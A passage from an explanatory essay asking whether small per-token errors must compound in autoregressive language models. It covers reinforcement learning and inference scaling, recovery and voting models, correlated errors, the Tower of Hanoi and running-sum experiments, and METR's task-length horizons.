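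On balance, reinforcement learning can build new abilities from skills a model already has, though not dependably, and it is poor at teaching skills the model lacks. Most of the evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models with no more than a few tens of billions of parameters. Even if reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, that is more valuable than critics sometimes suggest. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. Raising its success rate to nine in ten makes it more useful and also addresses the error argument, which is about reliability.

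### More computation per answer

A developer can also improve results without further training, by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or make more attempts. Ord found that 100 times the computation often takes a reasoning model from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, including AIME and ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles. If the odds of success grow by the same factor with every tenfold increase, the curve looks like this:

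| Computation per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 94% |
| 10,000 times | 98% |

In the middle of the range, accuracy rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in computation. The last two rows are extrapolations, and Ord notes that some models level off below 80%.

The success rate from repeated attempts follows a different formula, but raising it also takes more and more compute. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in about 460. The correct attempt still has to be picked out. A proof checker or test suite can do this, and voting among the answers sometimes can, but pass@k does not include the work of selection.

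The effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches models to use long chains of reasoning well. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that the longer chains brought most of the benefit. In his comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model did only a little better than its predecessor at equal length, but much better when it used about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning may have added only 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but a user who wants the full benefit pays for the extra tokens with every answer.

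### How quickly the cost falls

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that this burden shrinks quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, an 8.6-fold reduction. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold over a full year.

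Epoch AI estimates that the price of having a model do a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In its example, a programming job costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. At the faster rate, the price falls to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it falls to $10,000 and then $2,000. The improvement from 20% to 80% multiplies the cost of an answer by 100, and at these rates falling prices would cancel that increase in two to three years.

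These savings come from better chips, more concise reasoning and smaller models that learn from the output of larger ones. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and models trained on the output of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks. Costs also fall for a fixed level of ability, so a customer who always wants the best available result will keep paying high prices, since developers use cheaper computation to attempt harder tasks. Ord is right about what new abilities cost when they arrive, but this is a poor guide to their cost a few years later.

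### When longer reasoning does harm

More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to OpenAI's o1-mini, on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell both as they added parallel lines of reasoning, with a vote to choose the answer, and as they made the models search deeper.

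Their explanation treats a mistake as a deviation from the ideal line of reasoning. At each step the deviation grows by a factor of e^λ on average, and the model adds fresh noise with variance σ². If reasoning fails once the total variance exceeds a tolerance Ψ, the longest useful chain is about

N* = (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²).

With λ = 0.05 and a tolerance 100 times the noise variance, N* is 24 steps. Halving the noise variance raises it only to 31, because N* depends only logarithmically on the noise variance. The formula assumes that λ is positive, meaning that old errors keep growing. If the model corrects errors faster than they grow, λ is negative, the deviation stays bounded, and with enough tolerance there is no maximum length.

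The experiments show that more reasoning can hurt, but they don't establish a fixed limit for all models. Li and colleagues extended the useful length of reasoning by having the model periodically summarise its progress and discard the earlier steps. Khatri and colleagues found that models trained with room for 32,000 tokens ended up better than those limited to 14,000. The useful length seems to depend heavily on training, and a preprint that tests nothing newer than o1-mini is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

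### Further curves of the same kind

These routes do not escape diminishing returns. In each of the measured curves, a fixed proportional improvement takes a fixed multiple of the compute already in use:

| Where the extra compute goes | What it halves | Multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, by the refitted Chinchilla formula | Reducible loss | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning, in the largest run of Khatri and colleagues | Remaining distance to a ceiling of 64.5% | 1.5 |
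| Reinforcement learning, by Ord's estimate for AIME | Odds of a wrong answer | 10 |
| Computation per answer, by Ord's estimate for AIME | Odds of a wrong answer | 3.2 |

The multiples measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show why having several scaling curves helps a developer. When pretraining becomes expensive, the developer can put additional compute into reinforcement learning or longer answers, which still use relatively little. Both produce larger gains with a stronger base model. Better methods can also raise the maximum performance or lower the cost of the same result, as shown by the experiments with training recipes and the falling cost of reaching a given FrontierMath score.

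Developers can scale up reinforcement learning with little added compute only while it uses a small share of the total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. If compute grew fourfold a year, a developer could reach that level in about 15 months. If budgets stopped growing and only the price-performance of chips improved, it would take nearly six years. Ord estimates that the tenfold increase would raise the score on a test like AIME from 80% to about 89%.

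## Whether small errors per token must compound

A model that solves 89% of competition problems could still fail at much longer tasks if every token carried a fixed risk of ruining the answer. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture he gave in March 2024 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he applied the error argument's formula, (1 − e)^n, to single tokens, where e is the probability that a token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. He concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated this conclusion in September 2025.

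If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens. Cutting e to 0.1% raises this to about 700 tokens, but the chance of success still falls toward zero as answers get longer. To get half of its 14,000-token answers right, a model could average no more than one fatal error in about 20,000 tokens. Reasoning models solve problems with chains of thought that long, so either fatal errors are already that rare or the formula describes these models badly.

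### What the formula assumes

The formula needs the same error rate at every position, errors that are independent of one another, and no recovery after a wrong token. A more general version drops the first two assumptions:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ).

Here eₜ is the probability that token t takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, given that no earlier token has. This product falls to zero only if the risks add up without limit. Suppose the risk is 1% for each of the first 100 tokens and halves with every further 100. The risks then add up to 2, and the chance of success levels off at about 13%, however long the answer gets, even though every token still carries some risk.

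Errors that cluster also do less damage than the formula implies. If a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten and gets 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth, its average error rate is 1%, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers are correct. In the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun acknowledged that independence between errors is "a very strong assumption".

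Dependence between errors can also make them more frequent, because a model that reads its own mistakes may make more of them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches the risk of an error at step t as about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the risk when there are no earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect. If q were 0.1% and c were 0.01, the risk would reach 0.27% at step 100 and 0.72% at step 200. The paper has no measured value for c, so the formula only illustrates how errors could spread.

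Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If one wrong line disqualifies the whole text, the model can't fix it by writing more. But a mathematician who wants a valid proof doesn't mind if the model tried a bad idea first and abandoned it. By that standard, a wrong token ruins the answer only if the model never corrects it.

### How many tokens are decisive

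Most tokens are easy. After "the United States of", hardly any model will get the next word wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, and they give these a separate error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

The number of decisive tokens is k. Their error rate is e_key, and the much lower error rate for all other tokens is e_non.

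The estimate of 5% to 10% comes from earlier studies. One found that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended appreciably on distant context. Models that predicted those tokens well also did well on practical tasks, but how well they predicted the rest had almost no relation to task performance. In other experiments, changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the words was enough to reverse a model's decision.

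How fast success declines depends on how k grows with the length of the answer. Apart from the first row, this table assumes 9 decisive tokens in the first 100, a 1% error rate on each, and no errors anywhere else:

| Growth in the number of decisive tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is decisive | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| In proportion to length | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
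| With the square root of length | 91% | 75% | 40% |
| With the logarithm of length | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| No growth after the first 100 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow as in one of the last three rows, in which case success would fall as a stretched exponential, fall as a power law or stop falling. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a stable share of decisive tokens means that k grows in proportion to length. Success then still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. They suggest that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions, which may be true of an essay but is hard to believe of a long proof in which every lemma requires new ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

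Concentrating the same errors on fewer tokens would not help either. If the average error rate stayed at 1% and all the errors fell on the decisive 9%, each decisive token would be wrong 11% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then be correct about 0.0025% of the time, slightly less often than under LeCun's formula. A token can also be decisive without depending on distant context. A minus sign may depend only on the line above it, but losing it can ruin a calculation. The two-rate model is a good reason not to use a language model's overall error rate as e, but errors still compound under it.

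### Recovery from a wrong step

An autoregressive model can't change a token once it has written it, but it can write "wait, that's wrong" and try again. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. If e is the chance of slipping at each step and r the chance of getting back, the probability of being on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n.

This reduces to LeCun's formula when there is no recovery. With any recovery, the second term shrinks toward zero as length increases, and success levels off at r/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 10%, success levels off at 91%. If both are 1%, it levels off at 50%. Miranda suggests testing which formula better describes how success changes with length, but reports no results.

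Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested recovery directly in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed what the model had written. Some changes were harmless rewordings. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact. The same model then continued from that point eight times.

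In most cases, the models still solved nearly all of the problems in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered better, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones. Recovery required more reasoning, and noise and misleading steps sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long. Expressions of doubt such as "let me check" seem central to recovery. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell, even though the content was the same.

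Reasoning models are also much better than older models at finding mistakes. On a test that asks for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, GPT-4 found 44% of the errors in multistep arithmetic and OpenAI's o3 found 91%. On word sorting, GPT-4 found 35% and o3 found 64%.

These results probably overstate recovery on hard problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and another model wrote the faulty steps. A model may be less likely to detect a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy dropped substantially when the first step of a model's reasoning was a correct final conclusion altered slightly to make it wrong.

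*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that ignore a wrong step, correct it explicitly or build on it. In one example, researchers inserted a contradictory claim about the order of three objects, and Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, accepted it and gave the wrong answer.

Developers can train models to recover from errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes training that randomly corrupted a model's intermediate results, so the model could reach a low loss only by learning to detect and correct the errors. Such training doesn't help when nobody can undo an error, as when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, because r is then zero.

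### Three votes instead of one

A developer can also reduce the error rate of each step by checking it. Suppose a model attempts each step three times and keeps the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of error and the attempts are independent, that probability is

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success rises from about 0.004% to about 74%, for three times the computation. The vote has to take place at every step. Three complete answers with a 0.004% chance of success each would produce a correct majority only about six times in a billion.

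A reliable checker reduces error more than a majority vote does. Arbuzov and colleagues give the error after m independent samples as e^m, where e is the error rate of one sample. With three samples at 1%, that is one in a million. This formula is the probability that every sample is wrong, so it holds only when a verifier can pick out a single correct sample, and it is far too optimistic for a majority vote.

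All of this depends on independence. In a simple model of shared errors, all attempts at a step give the same result with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. The correlation between their errors is then ρ, and the benefit of voting shrinks quickly as it rises:

| Correlation | Error per step with three votes | Success over 1,000 steps with three votes | Success with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
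| 0 | 0.03% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 28% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.32% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.61% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

More votes hardly help once errors are correlated, because an error of ρe remains however many attempts the model makes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different statistical model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts N correlated votes into an effective number of independent votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than about 3.3. In the same study, prompting the model to use a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem.

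Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from questions whose official answer is wrong, but the pattern also appeared in a larger set of 349 models.

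*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Voting works much better against random slips than against misconceptions. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over ten different wrong answers, the right answer will win a large vote. If the other 60% all goes to the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general result that, with enough votes, a model's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting among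 several chains of thought raised the score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They think such methods work for reasoning because the mistakes vary between samples, but fail when the model lacks a fact, because every sample then goes wrong in the same way.

Another language model is therefore a weaker safeguard than a checker that works differently. Models acting as judges in the 71-model comparison overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A proof checker doesn't share those errors. LeCun's proposed redesign also evaluates whole answers. The system he described in his interview scores how well a possible answer fits the question, searches for one with a good score, and only then turns it into text. Miranda argues that the relevant comparison is between autoregressive models with and without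 a verifier, since a verifier provides much the same protection without abandoning token-by-token generation.

### When training never teaches the plan

Checking can make up for occasional errors when a model usually gets the next step right, but some models may never learn that step. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) separates two problems that critics often treat as one. In use, a model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to more. In training, it always receives the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing, and this can prevent it from learning to plan.

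They demonstrated the training problem with a small path-finding task. Several separate paths lead from a start point, and only one ends at the goal. For example, the paths might be 7 → 12 → 30 → 5 and 7 → 41 → 8 → 26. The model receives all six connections in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 26, and has to write 7, 41, 8, 26.

The task is easy when working backward from 26. Only 8 leads to 26, only 41 leads to 8, and 41 connects to the start. Reversing this sequence gives the answer.

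Teacher forcing makes most of the sequence easier to predict. When the model predicts 8, it already has the correct 41 in its input, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 41. It can find 26 from 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the first choice, between 12 and 41, requires the model to look ahead.

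Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about planning from the later tokens. It has to learn the whole backward search from whether that one choice was right. A search with two correct steps and one wrong step gives a useless answer, so the model gets no credit for being partly right. If each of l steps could use any of C procedures, there are C^l combinations to search, or 10,000 for ten procedures and four steps.

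The experiments matched this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three learned to fit the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose a path at random. They succeeded about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

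The usual defence of next-token prediction is the chain rule of probability, the product formula behind every autoregressive model. It guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists for every task, including this one, but not that training will find it. LeCun's formula doesn't describe this failure either, because it assumes a small error at each token. Here the first choice is wrong at least half the time, and when it is, nearly everything after it follows correctly from that wrong choice.

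Two changes to training confirmed the cause. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even those without pretraining learned the task. The second change replaced the answer in the input with placeholder tokens, so the models had to predict the whole path at once and could not use the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the last parts of the path first, but on most graphs they could not even fit the training examples.

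Diffusion language models can work on many tokens at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines one that fills in a block of text over several passes. When asked to state its answer before its reasoning, the model first favoured 9, then worked out the reasoning further down and changed the answer to 8. An autoregressive model would already have committed to 9. But DiffusionGemma sometimes fixed on an early answer before its reasoning had settled, so working on many tokens together allows planning but does not guarantee it.

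Ordinary models can also avoid the problem by writing the backward search as a chain of thought before giving the path. Each step then needs only one lookup, as in the reversed task. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not allow this, so their result applies most directly to planning that a model must do before it writes anything. It still shows that more examples of finished answers may not teach a model the reasoning behind them.

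### The theorem of process collapse

A theorem from 2026 appears to restore the general limit. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, considers a model trying to decide whether a statement is true. Its decision advantage is 0 if its internal state predicts the truth no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. Liao assumes that each step of reasoning multiplies the distinguishability of the true and false cases by at most η, a number below 1. After L steps, the advantage is then at most

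ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ × η^L,

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start. It falls below a chosen threshold τ after about

L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η)

steps. Starting from an advantage of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.1 and η = 0.95, reasoning becomes unreliable after 31 steps. With η = 0.999, it lasts about 1,600.

The result depends on the assumption about η, because exponential decay follows in one line once every step destroys a fixed fraction of the information. Liao writes that this assumption is an idealisation, not derived from how language models work. The theorem also assumes a single line of reasoning with no backtracking, no resets and no outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty, so it excludes most of the ways a model could recover.

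There is good reason to doubt that η is below 1 for a language model whose whole text still fits in its context. Each step adds a token and leaves the earlier ones in place, so if the question and the first 500 steps distinguish a true statement from a false one, they still do after step 501. Assuming that η is below 1 would suit a system with a small memory that it partly overwrites at every step. A language model may still fail to use information that remains in its context, especially in a very long one, but how quickly that happens has to be measured.

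The theorem also implies that the decision advantage never exceeds its value before the first step. Yet after long reasoning, models often solve problems that they can't solve immediately. The question already contains the information that determines the answer, but the model needs computation to extract it. A measure that counts only information doesn't capture the benefit of this computation.

Liao's experiments don't close the gap. One simulates an agent that sometimes steps backwards because the program adds noise, so it can't show that language models produce such noise themselves. In another, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o chose moves in a text adventure, and agents explored more when a program divided the game into phases and removed repeated moves. The program stored each choice and reused it whenever an agent came back to the same room with the same options, so an agent with no rule against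 repetition could easily go in circles even if its reasoning didn't decay.

Liao recommends doing long reasoning in shorter segments and consolidating the results between them. This can be useful whether or not the theorem applies, particularly if a checker approves each result before the next segment begins. Later steps can then build on an error only if the checker misses it.

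## How success falls with task length in experiments

If every step carried the same risk of a fatal error, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A model that completes 80% of 100-step tasks would complete 64% of 200-step tasks and only 17% of 800-step tasks. Researchers have checked this prediction on puzzles, where they can count the steps, and on software tasks, where they measure length by how long a skilled person takes.

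### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Early results seemed to favour the critics. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem. They reported limits whether they put examples in the prompt, trained on questions with answers, or trained on every intermediate step. They also showed mathematically how errors accumulate when a model applies an imperfect operation many times, whether side by side or in sequence. Long multiplication involves both. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, followed by a chain of additions and carries. If each product had a 1% chance of error, all 16 would be right 85% of the time. Two 20-digit numbers would require 400 products, which would all be right 2% of the time.

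The models of 2023 had not been trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that had been. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length while the rules stay the same.

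The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A constant error rate doesn't quite explain the results. At a constant rate, a model with even odds of getting past move 40 should solve five disks (31 moves) 58% of the time and six disks (63 moves) 34% of the time. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that success stayed high up to five or six disks and then dropped sharply to zero. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a model makes more errors per move when it attempts a longer puzzle in one go.

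Critics objected that the longest solutions don't fit into an answer. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. The Apple researchers replied that the failures occurred well within the models' limits, and they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their reply is convincing for eight disks, where the solution would take only about 2,600 tokens.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. They evidently knew the method, though they must have seen this textbook exercise many times in training. The test doesn't show that they could carry out the method. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each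 move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may offer many plausible moves at every step.

Another objection concerns River Crossing, a different puzzle in the study. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions had no solution, so the models could only fail on those. This is a serious flaw in that part of the study, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

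### A running sum

A model can fail a long puzzle because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while doing it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause by giving models everything they needed to know. Each model had a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

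The experiment covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer directly without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would give a 50% chance, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first step was well above 95.5%.

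Sinha and colleagues used the same assumptions as LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length at which the model succeeds with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
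| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the model would appear to have almost stopped improving, which is the illusion in the paper's title. LeCun's formula therefore also gives some reason for optimism, because when accuracy is already high, a small reduction in the error rate has a large effect on long tasks.

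We can't tell from the formula how much compute each tenfold reduction in errors takes. In the experiment, larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. But Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from each family.

The errors were not independent. To find out why accuracy fell during a run, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many of these were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and this happened in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues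 call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue the pattern. They also worked without their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Deleting old answers from the context helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation. Telling these models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

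Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that had to answer at once, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not manage more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. A model can split the list into groups and add each separately, so the result is weaker evidence about work in which every step depends on the last. Still, both estimated error rates are well below the 1% that LeCun's critics and supporters often use as an example.

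### A million moves without an error

A model that makes one error in 10,000 steps would still have practically no chance of finishing a million steps. But Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without a single wrong move.

They split the task as finely as possible, with one call to the model per move. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed on to the next call. The calls left out the rest of the puzzle's history, so a long text or earlier mistakes could not confuse the model. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. The contrast with the Apple results suggests that the models in the Apple experiments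 failed because they wrote the whole solution in one output.

Each move then went to a vote. The system kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If an answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong:

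| Required lead | Remaining errors | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | One in a thousand | Practically 0 |
| 2 | One in a million | 35% |
| 3 | One in a billion | 99.9% |

Requiring one more vote of lead divides the number of errors by about a thousand, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In principle, a much worse model that got one answer in ten wrong would still have a 98% chance of a perfect solution with a required lead of eight votes.

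These calculations assume that errors are independent. To make that assumption more realistic, the third part of the method discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Error rates rose steeply, to around 10%, once an answer passed about 700 tokens, because the model's analysis had usually become confused. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them produced more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even with these precautions, one move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, and in a longer or more varied task, a single step like that could make the whole task fail.

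The run took at least 3.1 million calls to the model, three for every move. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models they compared, saving thousands of dollars. Dividing the task into single moves also kept the cost down, because a vote counts only if two answers match exactly, and long answers rarely do. At an error rate of 1% per move, asking for 100 moves per call would multiply the expected cost by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000. This calculation fits an earlier finding by Sinha and colleagues that voting on complete answers helped only slightly.

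Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt because they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight. Models often propose that strategy themselves when asked, so supplying it helped only a little. Dividing the task into steps, each with one correct answer that the model would probably find, helped more. Someone writing a new proof or a large program doesn't start with such a list of steps. Early experiments in which models also divided up the task gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but Meyerson and colleagues leave the general case open. The run has no practical use in itself, since a short program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, but it refutes the claim that a system built on next-token prediction must fail at a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps.

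### Task length in human time

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps. METR therefore measures their length by how long they take a human expert. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). People with experience in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then lets a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

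P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls, and h, the model's 50% time horizon, is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that is long only because it repeats, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

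By this measure, the length of task that models can complete has grown from 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). This is an 18-fold increase in 14 months. If errors per minute of work fell only as fast as the reducible loss does under the refitted Chinchilla formula, an 18-fold reduction would take about ten million times the compute. No developer increased compute by nearly that much, so the compute needed to lower the loss is a poor guide to the compute needed to complete longer tasks.

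Most published horizons are for a success rate of 50%, which is too low for much practical work. METR also reports 80% horizons, which in the original study were four to six times shorter but doubled just as fast. The gap between the two shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so it can be used to test whether errors compound at a constant rate.

### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest model of that decline comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Success then falls as radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

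P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

Under the formula, a model completes tasks of length h, its 50% horizon, half the time and tasks of length 2h a quarter of the time. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be just under a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%. If horizons double every four months, the delay would be about two years.

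A constant hazard would also explain why agents fail at long tasks. If an agent has to complete a series of subtasks and can't recover from failing any of them, its success rate should decline in this way. Ord said the pattern was only suggestive, and that he didn't know whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

The later measurements fit less well. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes:

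| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

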